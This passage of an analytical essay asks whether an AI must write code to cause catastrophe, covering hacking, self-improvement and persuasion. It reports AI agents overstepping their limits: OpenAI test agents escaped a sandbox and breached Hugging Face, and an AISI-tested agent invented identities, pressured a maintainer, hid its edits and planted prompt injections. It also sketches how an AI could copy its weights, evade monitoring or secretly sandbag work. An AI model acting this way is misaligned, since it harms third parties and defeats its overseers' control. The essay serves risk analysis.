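The 82% figure counts detections, including failed attempts, so it doesn't mean that 82% of successful break-ins needed no code. CrowdStrike's customers have paid for protection against malicious software, which gives attackers a reason to use other methods against them, and CrowdStrike benefits commercially if people believe that traditional antivirus isn't enough. "Malware-free" also doesn't mean code-free, since an attacker can type commands or run a short script without installing anything malicious.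 But some of the malicious software in the remaining 18% was probably old, and reusing an old program doesn't require writing new code. The share of intrusions that needed newly written code could therefore be higher or lower than 18%. The figure does support the claim that attackers commonly get in by exploiting trusted access.

AI-assisted attacks seem to follow the same pattern so far. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in them from September 2026. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are hacking harnesses that connect a model to conventional security tools. The model plans the steps, reads the results and adjusts. The NCSC said that the weaknesses these attacks exploited weren't new, and that the frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but didn't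 let anyone do things that ordinary attackers couldn't.

One of these frameworks, Artex, appeared in August 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The FBI warned that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Artex's developer has since taken it down, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

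Much of this is on the second rung of the ladder, but it's only indirect evidence about an AI that can't program. Nearly all the models people use with Artex can write code, and nobody has published a comparison with one that can't. A model that can't code would probably do worse whenever a tool broke or didn't quite fit the target.

### Attacks written in plain language

An AI agent that can read email and act on it gives attackers another way to break into a system. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The agent may then follow those instructions. This works because a language model takes in everything as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between its user's instructions and the attacker's.

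*The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and three colleagues, argues that people underrate these attacks by treating them as a single trick. The essay matches them to seven stages of a conventional intrusion, from first access to spreading and doing damage. In one demonstration, text in a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to start a video call and secretly livestream its user. In another, an email got an assistant to leak private data and copy the same instructions into the emails it drafted, which spread the attack to the recipients. Neither demonstration included all seven stages. Schneier and his colleagues don't think anyone can fix prompt injection in current language models, and recommend limiting what an agent can do after an attacker has fooled it.

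A text-only system could write these messages. If the agent that reads them can program, it can also write whatever code the attack needs, so the attacker doesn't have to. This also happens outside laboratories, and CrowdStrike says that attackers exploited legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations. But the attacker can do only what the victim has allowed the agent to do. Hijacking an assistant that can read a calendar and start video calls would seriously threaten its user's privacy, but would pose little threat to a power station.

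### What AI systems do on test networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' exercises.

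| Simulated network | Model | Reported | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
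| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI also estimated that the length of hacking task a model could do with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, and that the two newest models had exceeded even that trend. METR's data imply a similar rate for software engineering in general, as we'd expect if hacking mostly uses ordinary programming skill. But plenty of other abilities were improving over the same period, so the similar rates don't prove that it does.

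The Last Ones and Cooling Tower both start after the intruder has got in. Neither has active defenders, and The Last Ones doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. So they test whether a model can extend its access and reach a goal, but provide little evidence about whether it can break in or keep its access.

Zero Energy is much harder. AISI gave it stronger defences and deliberately planted no route for the models to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the two Astra models got through by forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, even though The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* puts it ahead of Mythos 5 on The Last Ones.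 Finding a route that nobody knows about seems to take rather different skills from following a planted one.

This is better evidence that code matters than anything in the reports about criminals. When the easy ways in were closed, the successful models made new tools. Still, the test probably exaggerates the need for new code a little. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying it ran the tests without internet access, so a model that lacked a tool couldn't download one. The network also had no real users to deceive.

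The other caveats are mostly about how far the result applies to real companies. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

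OpenAI had already reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named it OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, about seven months after the company first treated a launch as High, the level below. OpenAI was rating its own product, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. How long such refusals keep attackers from getting this ability depends on how quickly models whose weights anyone can download catch up. The Decoder reports that the best of these were four to five months behind the leading closed models on AISI's set of 70 separate hacking tasks. They were further behind on the simulated networks.

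### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In two incidents in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be solving exercises acted against real targets. Because the targets were real, the incidents give some evidence of how an agent would choose between writing code, using a stray password and fooling a person, which test networks can't show.

OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. The agents ran in a sandbox that was meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got online by exploiting a flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source of material relevant to their exercises. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of its infrastructure by combining login details that Hugging Face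 users had left exposed on the internet with flaws in the company's own systems.

The agents relied heavily on code. They escaped the sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. Once they could run commands on Hugging Face's servers, one of them wrote a program that let agents keep sending instructions to those servers. Within 13 hours of first running code on a single part of the system, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

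Anyone who found the exposed login details could have used them to get in, whether or not they could program. OpenAI's account also describes a smaller incident in May, when an agent with web access tried an exposed Hugging Face login while looking for a file it needed. That agent wrote no attack program and did not get near Hugging Face's internal systems. Comparing the May and July incidents suggests that code turned unauthorised use of somebody's account into control of the company's servers.

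OpenAI's account of the breach describes no step at which an agent persuaded a human to do anything. The agents did use plain language with each other. They had turned the package service into a message board, where they posted requests and shared passwords, tools and results. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this collaboration was the focus of a 91-page independent analysis by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research.

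The message board also let agents build on each other's work. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service using keys and code that earlier agents had left there. On the same day, other agents adapted an already public attack program to the machine they were on. An AI with weak coding skills could have regained the access more easily than it could have adapted the program, provided that a better programmer had already left the keys and code.

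The agent was looking for the answers to a test, and none of this required malice. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

### The fake identities in AISI's tests

AISI's own incident happened while it was comparing two simulated networks. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with open internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

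In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, software that anyone can use and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

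This attack needed both code and persuasion. The agent was trying to plant a program in a software project while posing as a contributor, and it had to write plausible code to pass as one. But the program could do nothing until a person accepted it. The agent programmed well enough to make the attempt, but it failed because it wasn't deceptive enough. A more persuasive agent with the same code might have succeeded, whereas a better program might only have been harder for the maintainer to spot.

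The agent also tried methods that relied less on its own code. It sent people messages and files to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it sent. It planted instructions for other AI systems to read, a technique called prompt injection. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. None of the serious attempts worked, and AISI found no resulting harm.

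AISI is cautious about its conclusions, partly because a mistake in the instructions for some runs made the exercise look impossible without going outside its limits, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI also can't be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real. Anthropic describes a similar ambiguity in incidents from its own testing, where Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet.

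Both July incidents also happened during hacking exercises, in which developers gave agents with strong programming skills a hacking problem and removed the usual filters. We should expect a lot of code under those conditions. The agents' readiness to use other methods when they were available is more informative. The Mythos 5 agent had a programmer's skills but still used fake identities, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone, presumably because a person stood between it and the goal.

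Coding ability matters more when the target is better defended. An AI may be able to break into a careless organisation with a published password and existing tools, but to break into a careful one it probably needs to find new flaws and write programs to exploit them, unless it can get somebody inside to help.

### Could hacking end civilisation?

Lone Pine, the sceptic in the 2022 thread, suggested that humanity might survive even an AI that could break into almost anything, because civilisation is resilient and only partly computerised.

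A cyberattack in November 2026 offers some support for this. It forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, to take a range of services offline. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that pensions and benefits were paid as normal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attack appeared to have involved AI tools, but IBTimes UK cautions that this wasn't the finding of a completed forensic investigation.

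*What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) lists several disruptions in the United States within a few days of the same month: a widespread Microsoft 365 outage, an hours-long halt to flights across the country, and problems at major banks. Officials haven't linked any of these outages to a cyberattack or to AI. They still show what happens when several large systems fail close together. Millions of people had a miserable few days before engineers got most things working again.

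However, nobody was trying to keep these systems broken. Most deliberate attacks are also weak evidence of how much damage is possible, because a criminal who locks a company's files usually wants the company to survive and pay. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malicious software will feature in a ransom attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. That would be serious, but an attacker who wanted destruction could instead wait until it had access to many systems, attack the backups, and then disable all the systems together.

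A second reply to Lone Pine is that computers control much of the physical world, including things people need to survive. The Korea Times reports that some British meat suppliers found their fridges warming up overnight after hacks on software that supermarkets use across Europe. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that Cooling Tower, the range that Mythos Preview solved in May, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Noah Smith's worry about sabotaged farm machinery is another example. The people who repair these systems rely on electricity, phones and payments themselves, so many failures at once would be far worse than the same failures spread over a year.

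This could conceivably kill a very large number of people, particularly if power and food distribution failed across a continent for months. Causing extinction would be much harder. A network intruder can't disable hand pumps, sacks of seed or manual valves, and it can't stop engineers from disconnecting machines and running them by hand. The farm machinery scenario would have to affect many manufacturers in most of the world at the right time of year, and food stocks would have to run out before the machines could be repaired. The researcher in *Scientific American* concluded that even nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, and it is hard to see how outages alone would do worse. Outages could conceivably contribute to a permanent collapse, but nobody has convincingly explained why the survivors would never recover.

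An intruder would also have to get much further than AI systems have so far. Mathur reports that, according to AISI, an attacker with a model like Astra would still need to get into the network and then avoid or outpace its defenders. To cause a catastrophe, the intruder would have to do this against thousands of organisations, many using AI to defend themselves, and keep doing it after the attack was widely known.

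An AI would also need somewhere to run. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting down the models. This worked, but it took a long time. OpenAI received an alert about odd activity on 27 June, traced it to the hacking exercises, and decided that it didn't need to stop them. It took the compromised package service offline on 5 July, resumed the tests on 7 July, and connected its agents with the breach only on 20 July, a week after the breach had ended. If an agent had used that time to set up copies elsewhere, it would have been much harder to stop.

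Lone Pine's objection is weakest against intrusions that are a step towards something else. An AI could hack systems to take money, chips, secrets that give it power over people, or access to a laboratory's equipment. The AI would still need a way to turn these into a catastrophe, but none of these intrusions depends on the power grid collapsing, so civilisation's ability to recover from blackouts doesn't help much against them.

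The most valuable target may be the company that built the AI. Its network holds the weights, the systems that train new models and the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. During the July incident, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They used it to try to complete exercises, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems. An AI that wanted to escape human control could have tried to use the same access to copy its weights or stop the monitoring from detecting it. Unlike disabling the whole internet, this would require attacking a few well-defended networks without anyone noticing, and the ability to write new code would be particularly useful for that.

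## Rewriting and improving itself

An AI that controlled the network where its developer trains new models could not only copy its weights but also try to make itself, or its successor, more capable. People most often call coding essential for this route, and the "necessary" line in the 2022 post was about it. In a comment on Not Relevant's post, a user called Shmi argued that what matters is the ability to increase your own intelligence "without bound", and that people have no frame of reference for that.

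### The seed AI

In a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good developed his 1951 remark about machines that do their own programming. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that was better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. The machines it designed would be even better designers. Eliezer Yudkowsky later called a program built to start this process a "seed AI". It doesn't have to be very clever at first, but it has to understand its own source code well enough to improve it.

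Suppose such a program spends much of its time searching through possible plans. It reads its search routine, finds a wasteful step and rewrites it. The new version searches more plans in the same time, which makes it a slightly better programmer, and it finds a flaw that the old version missed. If this continues, people only have to give the AI the skill of programming, because it can build the others. In late 2008, Yudkowsky began a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that a single system could race ahead of the rest of the world in this way.

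### Code and weights

The idea of a seed AI suits programs whose skill is in their source code. In a traditional chess program, programmers wrote the rules for judging a position, so improving a rule improved the play. A neural network's skill is in its weights. The program that runs the network does little except multiply and add, and much the same program could run a brilliant model or a useless one.

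An AI that studied the program would therefore learn almost nothing about why it was good at chemistry. It could open the weights file instead, but would find only billions of unlabeled numbers. Researchers have tried to find and change the weights behind individual facts, but nobody knows how to make a model smarter in general by editing its weights by hand.

Yudkowsky has acknowledged that AI did not develop as he expected. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an online chat from September 2021, he said he was unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required to start producing generalizing systems" and by how fast those systems improved with more computing power.

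Developers usually change what a model can do by training it further or training a new one. Training takes examples, a program that adjusts the weights, and a lot of chips, but nobody has to understand what the individual weights do. So an AI could improve itself without understanding how it works, whereas a seed AI would have to understand the code it was rewriting. However, a seed AI could test a rewritten routine in seconds, while training a leading model ties up very expensive chips for weeks or months.

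An AI could work on the harness around the model, the training software, the training examples, or the research that goes into the next model.

| What the AI improves | What it has to produce | Could it do this without writing code? |
|---|---|---|
| Its harness | New tools, procedures and instructions | Only the instructions |
| Training software | Faster programs | No, though it could describe an idea to a programmer |
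| Training examples | Text | Yes, if somebody else has written the training program |
| Research for the next model | Ideas, experiments, programs and conclusions | Partly, if people or another AI write the programs |

### Editing the harness

The closest thing to a seed AI so far is a system that rewrites its harness. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", an AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

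The system started with a single coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, it picked an agent from an archive, favouring those that had scored well and had few descendants. The chosen agent read the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The resulting agent then took a coding test, and joined the archive if it could still edit programs. The agents used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit themselves, and the model's weights never changed.

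On SWE-bench, which tests fixing problems in existing software, the agents' score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which tests coding in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of managing long texts, and a procedure for reviewing their own work.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and it did worse. This comparison is more informative than the headline scores because it suggests that the improved agents had also become better at making improvements. A version that kept no archive and always built on the most recent agent also did worse. Some changes that looked unpromising at first later became useful starting points.

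The original agent was deliberately basic, so part of the gain probably came from catching up with harnesses that human engineers already knew how to build. A harness also can't do much for a model that doesn't understand a problem. The agents couldn't change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. In principle, they could have rewritten the programs that train models, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later because training is expensive.

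The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several systems related to this one. Live-SWE-Agent makes new tools for itself while working on a task. Gödel Agent changes its own program while the program is running, which is one of the cases mruwnik raised when asking what counts as generating code.

All of these agents need to be able to program, though a new tool may take only a short script. Changing the harness's written instructions takes no code, because they are in ordinary language. A text-only system could suggest better instructions for itself, and a user could paste them in. This kind of self-improvement would probably bring smaller gains than new tools.

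### Speeding up training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) used Google's Gemini models to speed up the training of their successors. The models proposed changes to a program, an automatic test scored each new version, and the best versions became starting points for further changes. One target was a routine for multiplying large grids of numbers, which makes up much of the computation in training. AlphaEvolve made the routine 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

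This is a feedback loop, but a weak one. If every round saved another 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time, and savings tend to get harder to find. Anthropic gives its models a similar exercise, speeding up a small training program, but large speed-ups are easier to find there than in software that a company's engineers have been tuning for years.

Faster training doesn't by itself make a model smarter, but it lets the developer train more on the same chips. Speeding up training consists almost entirely of writing difficult code. A text-only system could think of a better way to multiply matrices, but a human engineer would have to program it, so the improvement would arrive only as fast as the engineer could write the code.

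### Writing its own lessons

A model can also change its weights by writing ordinary sentences. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a system called SEAL gives a model a passage and asks it to list several things that follow from the passage. An existing program then trains the model briefly on its own list, and the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it again.

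The researchers repeated this with many lists and trained the model to write more lists like the ones that had helped most. Its score on the questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. It did better with its own lists than with lists by GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI.

SEAL's second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. A small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, chose from a menu of existing tools that let it rotate or flip the examples to make more of them, and decide how fast and how long to train. The researchers tested five of its choices on each of eight puzzles. After the model practiced choosing, 29 of the 40 choices (72.5%) led to a right answer. Without that practice, 20% did, and a model that did no extra training solved none of the puzzles. The conditions were easy because the researchers had picked puzzles that the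 model could solve with good settings. Settings designed by people still did better.

In the first experiment, the model wrote only text. In the second, it operated software that people had written, which is the second rung of the ladder. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model's plan for changing itself could in principle be any program. SEAL and this later study both limited the model to producing training data and settings, because the range of possible programs is too large to search easily.

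SEAL is a good but small counterexample to the idea that an AI must write code to improve itself. People supplied the passages that the new knowledge came from, and questions with known answers showed which notes had helped. A model without such a check has to judge its own notes. Zweiger and colleagues make this criticism of other self-training methods, which they say are fundamentally limited by the model's current ability to evaluate answers.

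Games don't have this problem because the rules determine who won. Systems such as AlphaZero, which couldn't write code, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against themselves and training on the results. There is no equally easy and reliable way to score a plan for running a country, so it's unclear how much this kind of training could improve a text-only system outside games, mathematics and other subjects where a computer can check the answer.

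With SEAL's method, one model could also write lessons that train another. Developers already do something close to this, since they increasingly train new models on text from existing ones.

### Doing the research for the next model

Companies improve their models mainly through research. Researchers pick a question, design an experiment, write a program to run it and interpret the result. An AI that takes over these jobs is improving its successor more than itself, but the effect on the rest of the world is much the same.

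*An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement*, a post on LessWrong, builds its argument in steps. The sceptic rates it "unassailably true" that AI can write short programs, and "almost certainly true" that developers will use AI to speed up AI research. More capable AI can then help more with that research.

Anthropic made a similar case in a June 2026 blog post, "When AI Builds Itself". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Claude was then writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. Engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years earlier. The 45-fold increase in the company's later filing to investors probably measures something else and has a different starting point.

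Anthropic itself wrote in its post that "recursive self-improvement is not inevitable" and hadn't happened yet. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that more AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, but doesn't show "a great leap". Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology complained of a "hype train". Anthropic published the post days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to make its technology sound powerful.

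Giansiracusa is right about what the figures measure. They show that AI now types most of the code and probably does much of the thinking that goes into it. They don't show who chose the research questions or how much sooner the next model will be ready. The change is still important, because writing programs used to take up a large part of researchers' time.

A text-only system could contribute to this research by proposing experiments and interpreting results, but a human engineer or a different AI would have to write the programs.

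### When the loop speeds up

Even if every step in the sceptic's argument is true, an explosion may not follow. Better AI makes research faster, but the easiest discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more research. Which effect is larger depends on how much additional research improves the software.

Let *I* be all the research done so far. Let *S* be the level of the software, meaning how much research the AI can do per day on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose that

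S = I^r,

where *r* measures how strongly research improves the software. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that research accumulates at speed *S*:

dI/dt = S = I^r.

Each doubling of *I* takes twice as much new research as the one before, but the AI works 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^r = 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Each doubling of research multiplies the software level by | The next doubling takes | The eleventh doubling, compared with the first |
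|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.74 | 1.15 times as long | 4 times as long |
| 1 | 2 | Equally long | Equally long |
| 1.2 | 2.30 | 0.87 times as long | A quarter as long |

If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Real software can't become infinitely good, so the formula must stop applying before then. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

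Slowing growth can still be very fast. Suppose the AI, at its starting speed, would need a year to do as much research as people and machines have done so far. After five years, the software level would be 16 times as high with *r* at 0.8, and about 148 times as high with *r* at 1. With *r* at 1.2, the formula would reach infinity at exactly five years. Whether the first few doublings take weeks or decades may matter more than whether *r* is slightly above or below 1.

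Measuring *r* is hard because companies have been adding chips and staff while their software improved. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* experiment can't provide a measurement either, because test scores can't go above 100%, so a rise from 20% to 50% doesn't translate into a software level. The experiment also covered only the harness.

### Chips and experiments

The formula applies the speedup from better software to all of the research, but researchers also have to wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 50 for writing code and 50 for running experiments. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the project takes about 56 days, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. If coding takes no time at all, the project still takes 50 days, so faster coding can at most double the pace.

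The even split is only an illustration, but it shows how a company could produce eight times as much code without progressing nearly eight times as fast. Despite its code figures, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. This might change as AI takes over more of the work around the code, such as deciding which experiments to run.

Scarce chips can also turn an accelerating loop into a slowing one. Suppose that doubling *S* increases the speed of research by only 41%, because the AIs spend much of their time waiting for chips. The speed of research is then the square root of *S*, so that

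dI/dt = S^0.5 = I^(r/2).

With *r* at 1.2, the exponent falls to 0.6, and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last, so software progress slows. It would have been explosive with unlimited experiments.

However, the supply of chips isn't fixed. Better AI brings in money that pays for more of them, and faster training software like AlphaEvolve's gets more out of each one. An AI might also learn to get results from small experiments that used to require large ones. All of this would weaken the limit set by chips, though building data centres and chip factories takes much longer than writing programs.

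Human programmers would be a similar limit if the AI couldn't code. In the 100-day example, people would still need 50 days to write the programs even if experiments and all the other work took no time, so the loop couldn't keep accelerating. This makes the claim that code is necessary quite convincing for fast recursive self-improvement, but the AI that has the ideas needn't be the one that writes the code. A company could pair a text-only research AI with an ordinary coding agent, and the loop would no longer have to wait for human programmers.

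### Is self-improvement necessary for catastrophe?

Even if an AI needs to write code to improve itself, it might be able to cause a catastrophe without improving itself. In the 2022 thread, Daniel Kokotajlo thought humanity would probably pass the point of no return before recursive self-improvement began. Another commenter, RHollerith, recalled Yudkowsky saying in late 2021 that AIs which don't recursively improve themselves are "definitely dangerous". A third commenter asked to see the source.

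RHollerith found two passages about AI becoming more capable without improving itself. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said he could picture developers scaling a system up to human ability or somewhat beyond, even if it never rewrote itself or used other methods he had once thought necessary. He continued, "You could have fast capability gain well before anything like a FOOM started." The second passage, from a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, reads, "It later turned out that capabilities started scaling a whole lot without self-improvement".

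Both passages are about how AI becomes capable, and neither says that such an AI is definitely dangerous. In the first, Yudkowsky suggested that humanity might spend a while with AI at an "interesting not-superintelligent" level, though he wasn't sure this would help. RHollerith then conceded that the summary was "not particularly close to what he actually wrote".

Another part of the same September chat comes closer to what RHollerith remembered. Yudkowsky said he pictures the end of the world involving a system that people can make more powerful by "adding more computing resources to it". He imagined companies or intelligence services running stolen copies with the settings turned up until one of them killed everybody. In this scenario, the AI doesn't have to rewrite anything because people supply the extra power.

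But Yudkowsky also said that an AI significantly smarter than people in all respects would "obviously tend to FOOM", meaning that it would rapidly improve itself. One anonymous participant disagreed, and another thought that such an AI might find only marginal improvements, because current learning methods could already be close to the best possible. If that is right, scaling up would still be dangerous, but rapid self-improvement wouldn't follow.

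### Many copies at human level

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He considers an AI that can do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer, and assumes somebody builds one around 2036. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer would be left with enough chips to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each".

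That would be more than a thousand times the number of people who work at Google or Intel, and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Many of the copies might have the skills of highly paid scientists, engineers or traders. They could earn money to rent more chips and run more copies. Karnofsky compares them to an enormous population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the internet. He expects they could find ways to avoid being switched off, such as paying human allies to rent servers for them.

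In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a similar calculation for a much earlier date. He describes a powerful AI whose training chips could run millions of copies of it, which he says fits the size of the data centres projected for about 2027. Each copy would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though it might have to wait for the physical world or for other software. A million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking as 10 million to 100 million people, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

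In *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, a self-described non-specialist doubted that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrived within about a year, and thought many industries might have little use for them. The writer still found Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and thought it didn't depend on such large numbers.

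Karnofsky mainly argues about whether AIs could defeat humanity. He sets aside why they would try, and asks readers to imagine that people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. Without that assumption, the size of the AI workforce doesn't make it a threat. His argument is also weaker if many of the AIs are loyal to people and help them resist. He doubts that a balance of power between the AIs of different companies and governments would protect people, but only if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them.

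The argument requires little coding by the AI. The developer starts the copies on its own chips with its existing software, so the AI doesn't have to copy its weights to outside computers. Karnofsky's AIs can program, because they can do any remote job, and some of his suggestions rely on this, such as finding security holes in a company's servers. If they couldn't program, the copies would have to depend on negotiating skill, money, scientific ability and human allies. That would be a serious handicap, but a population of that size might have plenty of all four.

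### Would an AI want a better version of itself?

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by University of Houston law professor Peter Salib, argues that an AI would be more likely to pass up a chance to improve itself than to take it. Most stories about self-improvement assume the reverse, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib reasons that people usually fear advanced AI because it may have goals that conflict with theirs and be too capable to stop, and that an AI considering building a more capable AI has the same reason to worry.

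Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The steel collector starts taking apart the paper clip maker's hardware, then destroys the paper clip maker for trying to stop it. Giving the new AI the same goal as the original doesn't necessarily help. If each AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the original has built a stronger competitor for the same steel. Salib notes that words such as "fear" can be metaphors here, as long as the AI acts as though it had reasons.

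What happens then depends on whether the AI first becomes able to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so, or to make sure that a stronger AI shares its goals. An AI that can improve itself but doesn't recognise the danger may go ahead. Salib thinks this order is less likely, because people can already see the danger and still can't reliably control a stronger AI's goals. An AI of roughly human ability would be in the same position, and would prefer to wait. Salib also argues that AIs could cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than people can.

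The argument applies best to an AI that acts independently and cares about its own future. The AIs that now help to build their successors do so because developers tell them to. The agents in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* rewrote themselves because that was their task, whether or not they would have chosen it. An AI that wanted to stop improvement would have to refuse such work or secretly do it badly. Developers would probably regard either as a dangerous loss of control, even if it slowed progress.

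The risk of being replaced is also greater with some improvements than with others. An agent that gives itself a better file editor keeps its weights, so its goals probably change little. An agent that trains a new model from scratch has much less reason to expect the new model to share its goals. Salib's argument could therefore be right about new models without giving AIs much reason to avoid improving their own tools.

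Salib argues that even if AIs did refuse to improve themselves, humans might build a dangerous superintelligence without any help from AI, so "self-improvement is not a necessary condition for doom". He wants regulators to focus more on other dangers, such as AIs that hack, deceive people or control weapons, and people who use AI for bioterrorism.

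## Gaining power through persuasion and delegated decisions

In 2022, a user named Not Relevant asked for an example of a catastrophe in which an AI never writes code. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a "sufficiently charismatic chatbot" would be enough, once it became strategic about what it told people. This scenario requires the least direct action from the AI, which only produces words while people do everything else.

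An AI that makes good decisions cheaply might also gain power without a persuasion campaign, because people may keep handing it more decisions until they can't take back control. In both persuasion and delegation, people do work that programs do in other scenarios, so these routes are the most direct challenge to the claim that an AI needs to write code.

### Why words might be enough

Kokotajlo uses "point of no return" to mean the moment when it becomes too late for people to reduce the risk from AI, which could come well before an AI is in charge. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), he had already described technologies that might bring that moment closer. Some existed in weak form, such as recommendation feeds and software that tests which version of a message works best. Another was a coach that studies someone's past conversations and tells the user what to say to them next. He thought even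 a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal.

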